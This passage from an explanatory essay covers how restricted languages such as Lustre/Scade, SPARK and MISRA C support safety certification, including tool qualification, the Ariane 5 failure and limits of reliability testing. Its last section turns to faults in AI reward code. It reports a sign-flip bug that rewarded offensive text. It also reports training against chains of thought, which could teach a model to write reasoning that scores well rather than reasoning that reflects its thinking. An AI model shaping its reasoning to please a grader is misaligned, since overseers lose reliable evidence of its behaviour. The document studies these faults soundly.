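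Lustre doesn't avoid that difficulty entirely, because whether an output depends on a nil is undecidable in general. Colaço and his co-authors settled for a simpler rule that allows a stream to be nil only in its first cycle. The rule forbids `pre (pre x)`, because its second value is also nil and a single arrow replaces only the first. The programmer has to write `0 -> pre (0 -> pre x)` instead. A node may return a stream that starts with nil, and the caller can replace the nil with an arrow, but the main node's outputs must be defined from the first cycle.

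Scade 6 dropped `current` for the same reason. If the sampling condition is false for the first thousand cycles, `current` has no value to repeat and produces a thousand nils. Its replacement, `merge`, combines two streams, exactly one of which has a value in each cycle, so its output is always defined. `merge` also needs no memory of its own.

### Why memory and steps stay within bounds

Each `pre` in a program's text needs room for one value. The clock check ensures that no stream needs a queue, and neither the 1991 version of Lustre nor Scade 6 lets a node call itself. The compiler can therefore add up the memory before the program runs. A node used in four places, one for each wheel, needs four copies of its memory, and the compiler can count these copies from the text.

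The work per cycle is limited for similar reasons. Lustre has no statement for repeating something until a condition holds. The causality check guarantees that the equations can be ordered so that each comes after the ones it needs, and the compiler fixes that order once. Each cycle then runs through the equations, evaluating each at most once. For both the memory and time bounds, Colaço and colleagues require that any function the program imports from another language also run in bounded memory and time.

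MISRA C and SPARK can achieve much of Lustre's control over memory and work per cycle by adding rules against recursion, dynamic memory and open-ended loops, but a tool must then confirm that every loop ends. Lustre needs no such check because programmers cannot write an open-ended loop in it.

### From steps to milliseconds

A limit on the number of instructions per cycle limits the running time only if the time per instruction is also limited. Suppose the longest path through a step function has 20,000 instructions. A processor that runs at 100 MHz and completes one instruction per clock tick runs this path in 0.2 milliseconds. If every instruction took 51 ticks because it had to wait for memory, the same path would take 10.2 milliseconds, and the brake controller would miss its ten-millisecond deadline.

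The true figure lies in between and depends on the hardware. Most larger processors have a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and how long an instruction takes depends on whether its data is still in the cache. Halbwachs and colleagues wrote in 1991 that one can estimate the running time of loop-free code quite accurately on a given machine. This is still reasonable for a simple microcontroller. For a processor with caches, developers need a timing tool with a detailed model of the chip, or careful measurements with a safety margin.

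Jahier and colleagues therefore test results and timing separately. A Lustre program computes the same results whatever the length of the cycle, so developers can test them on an office computer, but they have to check the timing on the target machine.

Multicore processors make timing even harder to analyse. Colaço and colleagues describe an extension in which the engineer marks the parts of a Scade program that should run in parallel. The compiler splits them into separate tasks that exchange results through channels, without changing the program's outputs. But the tasks may delay one another, and the timing analysis happens afterwards, outside the language.

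### State machines and arrays in Scade 6

Equations suit filters and feedback loops. They are less convenient for systems that move between modes, as Halbwachs and colleagues found when they compared Lustre with Esterel, a synchronous language built on commands. Scade 6, released in 2008, therefore added state machines. The following one keeps a horn sounding after the alarm has gone off, until someone presses a reset button:

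```
automaton
  initial state Quiet
    unless if alarm restart Sounding;
    horn = false;
  state Sounding
    unless if reset restart Quiet;
    horn = true;
returns horn;
```

A transition marked `unless` takes effect in the same cycle, before the state's equations run. One marked `until` is tested after the equations and takes effect in the next cycle. If `alarm` and `reset` are both true, the condition for leaving each state is met, and without a limit on transitions the program could switch back and forth forever within one cycle. Scade 6 allows at most one transition per cycle, so the horn sounds and the reset cannot take effect until the next cycle.

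The order of testing can also create a circular dependency. Colaço and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 2 until it reaches 12 and then down by 1 until it reaches 0. With `until`, the program tests the counter after computing its new value. If it used `unless`, the test would come first and would need a value that depends on the test's own result, so the causality check would reject the program.

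The compiler translates state machines into ordinary equations with clocks, and the equations of each state run only while that state is active. The designers did this so that every new construct would fit with the existing language.

Scade 6 also has a `restart` operator that resets a node's memory to its initial state. To do this in Lustre, a programmer had to add a reset condition to every equation that stores a value between cycles, and could easily miss one.

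Arrays are the other large addition. Instead of a general loop, the language has operators that apply a node to every element or combine all the elements into one result. This line finds out whether any of the four wheels is about to lock:

```
any_locking = (fold $or$ <<4>>) (false, locking);
```

The compiler turns it into a `for` loop with exactly four rounds. The repeated node may have memory and may even contain a state machine. Colaço and colleagues model the command buttons in a fighter plane, where acceleration can make the pilot press the wrong one, so the pilot first selects a command and then confirms it with a separate button. They describe one button's behaviour as a state machine and apply it to an array of eight. Changing the number of buttons means changing one constant.

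### Observers and model checking

None of the four checks establishes that the equations are the right ones. The Lustre manual gives several ways of counting how often x has been true, and in the last of them the 0 and the 1 are the wrong way round:

```
N = (0 -> pre N) + if X then 0 else 1;
```

This counts how often x has been false, and it passes every check.

To find such mistakes, engineers can write the requirement as a second Lustre program, called an observer. It reads the inputs and outputs of the first program and returns a single truth value in each cycle, much as a reward function may return a score at each step. The requirement is met if that value is always true. An observer for the alarm might look like this:

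```
node Check (sensor, alarm: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var one_ago, two_ago: bool;
let
  one_ago = false -> pre sensor;
  two_ago = false -> pre one_ago;
  ok = (alarm = (sensor and one_ago and two_ago));
tel
```

It has no counter, so it would be hard to make the same mistake in both programs.

An observer can only check what has already happened. "Every critical situation must be followed by an alarm within five seconds" refers to the future, so Halbwachs and colleagues restate it in terms of the past. Whenever a deadline arrives, either there has been no critical situation so far, or the alarm has sounded since the last one. This works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, but not for properties which state that something good will happen eventually, with no deadline. The researchers consider this a small loss, because what matters is that a train never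 passes a red light, not that it eventually stops.

A model checker then goes through every state that the two programs can reach together. For the alarm that stops counting at 3, a state consists of the count and the last two sensor readings, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Only five of them can occur, if one treats the time before the first cycle as a series of false readings:

| State | Count | Last reading | Reading before that | Next state if the sensor is true | Next state if it is false |
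|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | false | false | C | A |
| B | 0 | false | true | C | A |
| C | 1 | true | false | D | B |
| D | 2 | true | true | E, alarm sounds | B |
| E | 3 | true | true | E, alarm sounds | B |

The alarm sounds in only two of the ten transitions, and in both, the current reading and the two before it were true. So the observer's output is true in every possible run, however long. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of readings.

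Colaço (2020) points out in the abstract of a keynote on SCADE that Scade programs are suitable for model checking because they run in finite memory. But the number of states can still be far too large to check one by one. Ten 32-bit memory variables already have 2³²⁰ combinations.

Induction avoids listing the states. It requires proving that the observer's output is true in the first cycle, and that if it is true in one cycle, it is true in the next. For the alarm, the second step fails at first because the assumption allows a state in which the count is 2 although the reading before the last was false, and from there the alarm would sound one cycle too early. No real run reaches this state, but the proof has to rule it out. The engineer can do this by also proving that the count is 0 if the last reading was false, 1 if only the last was true, and 2 or 3 if the last two were true. This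 is the same work as finding a loop invariant in SPARK. A tool may be able to complete the proof without the engineer's help by assuming that the output was true in several consecutive cycles, which is called k-induction. If the count is confined to 0 to 3, two cycles are enough for the alarm.

Halbwachs and colleagues began with induction but came to think that going through the states could be more efficient. Their model checker, Lesar, checked the control program of a nuclear plant, for which a colleague had written most of the critical properties in Lustre. The program calculated with real numbers, but Lesar needed no more than about 1,000 states because it ignored most of the arithmetic, allowing for any result the ignored calculations might have. A property that Lesar proves this way also holds for the actual program, but a failure it reports may be a false alarm.

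Engineers can also state assumptions about the outside world. In one example, two versions of a switch behave identically as long as nobody presses "on" and "off" at the same time. The researchers add this condition as an assertion, and a check with the observer shows in five states that the two versions always agree. The model checker does not verify the assertion, just as GNATprove does not verify `pragma Assume`, so the result can't be relied on if the real panel lets someone press both buttons at once.

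Newer tools still work on Lustre programs. *The CoCompiler* (2025) lists Kind 2, JKind and NKind alongside SCADE.

### Aircraft, power plants and rail

Colaço and colleagues report that by 2017 SCADE and its code generator had been used in about a hundred avionics systems at level A, the highest level. Bourke, in *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre*, lists the Airbus A340 and A380 among the aircraft. Verimag's *The Synchronous Language Lustre* names Airbus, Airbus Helicopters and Schneider Electric as users. The information on rail is less specific, but Bourke includes rail transport among the sectors and Siemens among the companies. The code generator is also qualified under EN 50128, the older rail standard.

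These figures come from people who develop SCADE or have worked closely with its developers. They are good evidence that certifiers accept the language in the most critical systems. Unlike the figures for SPARK, they include no comparison of faults with other languages, so any claim that SCADE programs contain fewer faults has to be based on which faults the checks rule out.

### What doesn't fit

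Programs that need unlimited memory cannot be written in Scade. Colaço and colleagues mention the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers by passing the integers through a chain of filters. Each new prime adds a filter, so the program grows for as long as it runs. A program that has to recognise any sensor reading it has seen before cannot be written in Scade for the same reason.

Other tasks are possible but awkward. Many numerical methods repeat a calculation until the result is accurate enough. In Scade the engineer must either fix the number of rounds, which may be too few for some inputs and more than necessary for the rest, or spread the rounds over several cycles and deliver the answer late. Text of arbitrary length, growing lists and searches through branching structures all need a maximum size, and the program must reserve memory for that maximum even if it is hardly ever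 reached. Compilers and web servers handle such tasks all the time, but a brake controller with four wheels and a few sensors rarely has to.

Projects usually write such parts in C and import them. Colaço and his co-authors do this for the square root in a node that solves quadratic equations, because Scade has no built-in one. If the imported function iterates until its error is small enough, and for some input the error never gets that small, the cycle never ends. The node also divides by twice the first coefficient, which may be zero, and none of the four checks detects that.

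## How does a restricted language support an application for certification?

A restricted language supports only part of the case that a developer presents to a certifier. To argue that a brake controller is safe, the developer has to establish five premises:

1. The requirements are right, so a program that meets them will brake safely.
2. The source code meets the requirements.
3. The source code has only one meaning.
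4. The compiler and any code generator preserve that meaning in the machine code.
5. The program's assumptions about its environment hold, including those about the sensors, the processor and the vehicle.

If all five are true, the controller brakes safely, but that conclusion doesn't follow if any one is false, however good the evidence for the others.

Most of what the avionics standard DO-178C requires supports one of these premises, though the standard doesn't list them. Developers write high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, write the source code and compile it. After each step, they check the result against what they started from and record which parts correspond. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) explains that many of these checks are there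 to catch errors people introduce when they rewrite the same software in another form.

Suppose a certifier is 95 per cent confident in each of the five premises and treats them as independent. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If a restricted language makes it 99.9 per cent certain that the code has only one meaning, that probability rises to 81 per cent. Certifiers don't calculate like this, and the premises are hardly independent, but the example shows that perfecting one premise helps little if the rest are neglected.

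### What each language contributes

| Premise | MISRA C | SPARK | SCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | No direct support | Writing contracts forces engineers to be precise | Engineers can simulate the model early and notice mistakes |
| The code meets them | Simpler code for reviewers; a directive to trace code to requirements | Proof that the code fulfils its contracts | Simulation, observers and model checking |
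| The code has one meaning | Rules against undefined behaviour, some of them undecidable | Language rules, plus proof that no run-time error occurs | The compiler's checks on types, clocks, causality and initialisation |
| Translation preserves it | A duty to choose and configure the compiler carefully | Little; projects use an ordinary Ada compiler | A qualified generator from the model to C, but then an ordinary C compiler |
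| Assumptions about the environment hold | A directive to check values from outside | Preconditions state the assumptions | Assertions state the assumptions |

The evidence a project submits also differs by language. A MISRA C project submits its compliance summary and deviation records. A SPARK project submits its proof results and the justification for anything unproved. A SCADE project submits the model, its test results and the documentation for the code generator.

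All three languages help to ensure that the code has only one meaning, which reviews and proofs of source code depend on. An engineer who reviews the slip formula takes 100 × 400 to be 40,000. If the machine code can produce −25,536 instead, the review does not cover the program that runs in the car.

Restricted languages help least with the requirements and the environment. A contract can state that the car's speed is between 0 and 400 km/h, but no tool can determine from the code whether the sensor's readings will stay in that range. Similarly, SPARK could not have prevented the faults in SHOLIS that came from the requirements.

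### Tests and structural coverage

Most projects rely on tests to show that the code meets its requirements. Under DO-178C, developers must derive every test from the requirements, not the code, because someone who reads the code first tends to write tests that confirm what it already does. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. The coverage they need depends on the design assurance level.

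| Level | Possible effect of a failure | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft crashes | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |
| B | Several people are injured | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | The pilot has to take over a task by hand | Every statement runs at least once |

Aircraft have anti-lock brakes as well. Suppose the controller releases a brake if A and (B or C), where A means that the aircraft is moving, B that the slip is above the threshold, and C that the wheel is slowing abruptly. There are eight combinations. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, for which four tests are enough:

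| Test | A: moving | B: slip too high | C: slowing abruptly | Release the brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 would be enough for level B, and test 1 alone would be enough for level C because it runs the statement that releases the brake. The number of tests needed for MC/DC grows slowly with the number of conditions. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives an example in which seven tests can replace all 64 combinations of six conditions.

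Tests with full coverage can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer forgets the brackets and writes `A && B || C`, which in the C language means `(A && B) || C`. All four tests give the same results as before and also achieve full MC/DC of the wrong program. The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true, as when a faulty sensor reports abrupt slowing while the aircraft is parked. In that case, the wrong version releases the brake.

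If A and B are false and C is true in test 2, coverage is still complete and the test exposes the mistake. A good requirement, such as "never release the brake of a stationary aircraft", would lead testers to try this combination. With the restricted language, a checker would also report the missing brackets, because Rule 12.1 of MISRA C advises programmers to make the order of operations explicit.

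Coverage also depends on which code ran, not the values it ran with. The slip formula without its guard contains no decisions, so a single test at 100 km/h covers it completely. To find the division by zero, someone has to think of testing at a standstill. DO-178C does require tests with abnormal inputs, but their number is limited.

Coverage helps developers find code that no test reaches. Since all the tests come from the requirements, a gap in coverage often means that the code does something the requirements don't include. A requirement may be missing, or the code may be dead code, which serves no requirement and should be removed. The developers may also have forgotten a test. Or the code may belong to a configuration that the aircraft doesn't use, in which case the developers have to show that it cannot run by accident.

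### When a proof can replace tests

A proof covers all the values at once, including a speed of zero. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets developers use proofs instead of reviews and some of the tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developers must justify every assumption the analysis makes. The analysis must also be sound, so a report of no errors from an unsound tool cannot replace a test.

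A SPARK project could therefore prove that the slip function meets its contract and skip the function's unit tests, provided that the contract includes every low-level requirement for the function. The tests would have run the machine code, but the proof concerns the source code, so the developers also have to show that the compiler preserves what they proved. They still need tests on the real hardware, because a proof about the source code can't establish that the processor, the sensors and the valve work together.

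Structural coverage doesn't apply to a function without tests, so DO-333 replaces it with other checks. The developers have to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or dead code. Without these checks, a function might set the valve correctly, as proved, and also change the threshold for the other wheels. In SPARK, the `Global` and `Depends` contracts rule out this side effect.

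### Qualifying tools

Tool qualification provides evidence that developers can rely on a tool's output without fully checking it. In avionics, DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool. Qualification is needed only if the tool both replaces or automates something DO-178C requires and produces output that nobody verifies. An ordinary compiler does not need to be qualified, because developers test the machine code it produces.

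A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's level and on the harm a faulty tool could do. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 |
| Miss an error, when the developers also use its results to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
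| Miss an error, with no such further use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall into two rows, depending on how developers use its results. Suppose a static analyser reports that no calculation in the brake controller can overflow. If the report only replaces the part of the code review that looks for overflows, TQL-5 is enough. If the developers also rely on it to leave out the code that would have handled an overflow, the tool needs TQL-4 at level A.

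DO-330's objectives for tool developers resemble those of DO-178C for airborne software, so a TQL-1 tool goes through much the same process as flight software. The tool's user also has duties, such as checking that it works in the project's own setting. Certifiers give credit for a tool only within a particular project, though a supplier can prepare the documents once and deliver them to many customers.

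The rail standard EN 50716 divides tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, have no direct effect on the executable program. T2 tools, such as test tools, can miss an error in the program but cannot introduce one. T3 tools, such as compilers and code generators, can introduce errors, so developers need evidence that a T3 tool's output is correct or that they would detect a mistake in it. That evidence may include a long record of successful use or a systematic test of the tool.

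For cars, ISO 26262 requires developers to assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they can draw on experience with the tool, assess how its supplier developed it, test it, or choose a tool whose supplier followed a safety standard. For the tools that need the most confidence, the standard recommends the last two methods over the others at ASIL C and D. A car manufacturer can therefore either qualify a code generator or check its output thoroughly.

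### KCG, a qualified code generator

KCG, which generates C or Ada code from SCADE models, has been on the market since 1999. It must be qualified at TQL-1 for use on level A software because it can introduce errors into that software. Colaço and colleagues describe how its developers met such requirements.

The developers first wrote a specification of the source and intermediate languages, with formal rules for what the compiler must accept and how it must transform each construct. The rules for the compiler's checks alone take up about 100 pages, and the detailed design takes up more than 1,000. One team wrote the compiler from this specification, and an independent team tested it against the same specification. The developers also recorded which part of the compiler's roughly 50,000 lines of code implements each rule.

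In 2005 they chose to write it in OCaml, a functional programming language that was unusual in certified work. Standards tend to push companies towards established technology, so they had to convince people that OCaml was suitable. Their main argument was that a rule in the specification looks very similar to its implementation in OCaml, which makes it easy to check one against the other. They also simplified OCaml's run-time system to meet the standards.

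The small language made qualification much easier. Qualification also limited what the language allows. A more precise check for uninitialised values would have accepted more programs, but the designers would have had to justify each "safe" verdict to certifiers. This was one of their reasons for choosing a simpler rule.

With KCG, developers don't have to check the generated C against the model. For handwritten code, DO-178C requires reviewers to confirm that the source code implements all the low-level requirements and nothing else, follows the architecture and the coding standards, and is accurate and consistent. A SCADE model usually takes the place of the low-level requirements, so using the qualified generator can replace most of this review. Ansys adds that developers can measure coverage on the model instead of the generated code, because full coverage of the model implies coverage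 of the code.

Ansys estimates that verification can take up to 80 per cent of the budget for high-integrity software, so the savings may be large, though it has an obvious interest in the estimate. A lot of work remains:

- Someone has to write requirements from outside the model and check the model against them. A model that defines its own requirements would always meet them.
- The developers have to test the machine code on the target computer, and analyse its timing and use of the stack.
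- SCADE models typically cover 60 to 90 per cent of the embedded software, so the drivers and other handwritten parts still need the usual reviews.
- The C compiler can make mistakes.

Compilers often add code or reorder operations, so LDRA warns that at level A, coverage of the source code isn't enough. Ansys offers customers a Compiler Verification Kit, with samples of the kind of C that KCG generates, to try out on their own compiler. Samples are useful because KCG produces C in a limited number of patterns. Human programmers write far more varied C, so a representative sample of their code would be much harder to put together.

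### Compilers with a correctness proof

Tests of a code generator can only try a finite number of programs. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a mathematical proof that covers every program it can compile. Its developers wrote both the compiler and the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which checks each step of the proof by computer. Roughly, they proved that

if CompCert translates a program S into machine instructions M, and S has no undefined behaviour, then M does only what S allows.

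The restricted language helps to meet the theorem's condition that S has no undefined behaviour. If the slip formula can divide by zero, S has undefined behaviour and the theorem guarantees nothing about M. A MISRA C checker can help to establish the condition, and a sound analyser can do so more reliably. The proof of the compiler therefore depends on the language rules and doesn't replace them.

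Vélus does the same for the data-flow core of Lustre. It passes its output to CompCert, so the proof covers every step from the equations to the assembly code. When Colaço and colleagues wrote about it in 2017, it was a prototype that could not yet reset a node's memory. Later versions added resets and state machines. KCG handles the full Scade language, but its users need separate evidence for the C compiler.

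Even a proved compiler requires some trust. The definitions of C and of the processor's instructions must be correct, and so must Coq and the programs that turn the proved compiler into an executable program. The theorem ends at assembly code, so it does not cover the assembler and linker. Still, these are fewer and more stable things to trust than a whole compiler.

A better argument for correctness doesn't automatically make certification easier. Colaço and colleagues remark that fitting a formal proof into the industrial standards is not just a scientific problem. DO-330 requires plans, requirements, records and reviews, which a theorem doesn't supply. Their next goal for KCG was a computer-checked proof of the generator. They had begun a proof by hand for the core of the language, but concluded they could not extend it to the full language with enough confidence.

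### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), is detailed enough to show which premises failed.

Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier rockets, this had allowed an interrupted countdown to resume without a 45-minute wait for a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989, but Ariane 5 didn't need it.

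This part converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The number exceeded the 16-bit limit, Ada raised an exception, and the unit shut down, as its specification required for any exception. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, so it swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

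The language and the compiler worked correctly. Ada defines what happens when a conversion overflows, and the machine code did that. The supplier had also followed its specification. The requirements were wrong because they kept a useless function running and shut down a working computer. The assumption about the environment was also wrong, since the velocity went far beyond what the software could handle.

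The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of overflow. They protected only four, because the computer was not supposed to use more than 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the one that failed, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4.

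A range proof would have had to show that the number being converted always lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Nothing in the code limits the rocket's velocity, so a tool like GNATprove would have reported the conversion as unproved. The engineers already knew this from their own analysis. To complete the proof, they would have had to add a precondition limiting the velocity.

A proof that used Ariane 4's limit would have succeeded, and the rocket would still have crashed. Suppose the number reached at most 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to the velocity. The proof would be correct for Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 the number would reach about 50,000. The proof assumes a trajectory because the velocity comes from a sensor, not from the program.

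The proof might still have saved the rocket by making the assumption visible. The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the decision from outside reviewers. A precondition would have put the assumption in the code that the Ariane 5 team took over. If the team had also written Ariane 5's velocities into the contract for the sensor data, the tool would have reported the contradiction. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so it isn't clear that anyone would have supplied those velocities.

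A test would also have exposed the failure, since simulations with the real trajectory reproduced it after the accident. Before the flight, the project had run many simulations of the whole rocket, but with a software model in place of the real units, partly because the units counted as fully qualified through their own tests. None of those tests had used the new trajectory.

The Board recommended that engineers identify all the implicit assumptions in the flight software, check the range of every variable, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of an argument instead of checking that the verification had been done. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes the Board's emphasis on poor software engineering and examines the accident from a system engineering perspective. Judging by the five premises,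 that view is largely right, because the two that failed both concern how the software fits into the rocket.

### Do the prescribed activities work?

Standards prescribe activities, but hardly anyone has measured how much these activities reduce failures, so the lack of a good study on MISRA C is typical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still cannot agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) implies about a system's dependability.

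DO-178C prescribes objectives and leaves the methods to the developer, which makes it more flexible than a list of techniques. But its objectives still concern activities, such as reviews and coverage analysis, rather than failure rates, so this flexibility doesn't answer the objection.

A better reply is that the methods have worked in the past. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how much this is worth. If a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and one had no prior opinion about how often it succeeds, the probability that it will succeed in the next project is

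(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or 92 per cent, that the next project will succeed. SCADE has been part of about a hundred level A systems. If all of them had met their targets, the probability for the next would be 101/102, or 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent chance of missing the target is high for a flight control system. The calculation also assumes that all the projects are alike, and nobody has shown that any of the hundred met a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

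### One failure in a billion hours

A common target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. This assumes that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, for a fleet total of about 100 million hours. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

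The target formally excludes software faults, so certifiers don't ask developers to prove that their software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini object to this exemption, arguing that if engineers state the other risks in numbers, they should do the same for software.

No realistic test could provide the number. A system that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. With n copies on test, the expected time for r failures is

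D = μ × r / n

where μ is the average time to failure. Ten thousand copies would take about 11 years to produce a single failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, doubt that a project can usually afford to test more than ten.

A test without any failures doesn't help much either. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and one knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, the probability that it will run for another t hours is, according to Littlewood and Strigini,

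t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a one in a million chance of running for another billion.

Repairing faults as testing reveals them would take too long to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which six repairs cut the probability of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They then extended the curve to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. According to the curve, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

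Another idea is for three teams to write the program separately and for the three versions to vote on each result. If each version fails once in a million runs, the programs run once a second, and the versions fail independently, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. This isn't surprising, because an input that is hard for one team to handle correctly is likely to be hard for another.

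Despite these results, reliability can be quantified for some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing are enough if a system receives only one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini add that cheaper computers now make it possible to simulate far more hours of operation. But then one has to trust the simulation and the program that checks each result. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

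A brake or flight controller reads its sensors many times a second, so the exception for slow systems doesn't apply to it. Here proofs and language restrictions can contribute something that tests cannot. If a proof shows that the slip formula never divides by zero, the failure rate from that cause is zero, not just low. Littlewood and Strigini make much the same point about good practice in general, which gives some reason to believe that a program contains no faults but doesn't support any particular failure rate above zero.

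This belief is never certain, because the proof tool may contain a fault or the contract may leave out something important, as it did for the SSH program that derived its keys in the wrong order. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a proof is wrong, and nothing else is known about the program, confidence in the program can be at most 99.9 per cent. A wrong proof also gives no indication of how often the program will fail. The one in 1,000 is a guess without data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects such data.

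## What goes wrong in reward code, and which faults would a restricted language catch?

Most documented faults in reward code are in programs that run without error but reward the wrong thing. Coding rules, and proofs that no run-time error can occur, would have caught few of these faults. Contracts would have caught several, if someone had first written down what the reward should measure.

### What reward code looks like now

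For robots and games, reward code is typically a short function that reads the state of a simulator and returns a number. The function that penalises wheel slip in the simulated car is an example. A language model that solves mathematics problems or writes programs usually gets its reward from a grader. For mathematics, the grader extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a stored answer. For programs, it runs the submitted code on a set of tests. Researchers call training with such graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

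Developers write most reward code in Python, like the rest of the training software, though special languages such as reward machines also exist. Many MISRA rules would be unnecessary in Python, where ordinary integers don't overflow and an out-of-range array index raises an exception. Its numerical libraries are less safe, because their fixed-size integers can overflow and a division by zero doesn't stop the program. Python doesn't check types before a program runs, so developers who want that check need to add type annotations and use a separate tool.

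Language models write some of the reward code too. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for matching or improving on specifications that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tests that came mostly from DeepSeek-V3. Other graders are language models that read a transcript and score it. Coding rules apply to the code that selects what these graders read, but not to their judgement.

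Nobody seems to have surveyed how thoroughly developers check reward code, but some of the faults below went unnoticed until training had finished. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing graders before training, which means feeding them many generated answers to see which they accept. Security testers do this routinely, but the recommendation suggests that developers of reward code don't yet.

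### A flipped sign and a leaked input

An early example comes from OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a language model learned to continue texts in a positive tone. People compared its continuations, and a second model learned to predict their preferences and supplied a score. To keep the text natural, the developers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted away from its original behaviour:

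R = score − β × drift

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the developers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would have been rewarded for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty a second time, so the penalty kept its correct sign and only the score was reversed. The table below shows the effect on three texts, with invented numbers and β = 0.1.

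| Text | Score | Drift | Correct reward | Whole reward flipped | Penalty flipped as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and pleasant | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent and offensive | −2 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 200 | −23 | 23 | −17 |

With both flips, training rewards text that is fluent and offensive. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The developers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that any labeller should have been able to stop the training, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

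MISRA has no rule against a misplaced minus sign, and the flipped formula causes no run-time error. Lustre would have accepted it too. In SPARK, the postcondition `Reward = Score - Beta * Drift` would have caught a flip inside the reward function, because the proof would have failed once the reorganised code stopped matching it. It would have missed a flip elsewhere, such as in an optimiser that minimises the reward instead of maximising it. A single test that checks whether a pleasant text gets more reward than an offensive one with the same drift would have been as effective as the proof here.

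Another fault is letting the grader read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If the reward depends on it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it less reliable as evidence. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Anthropic's Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer chains of thought during the training of Opus 4.6.

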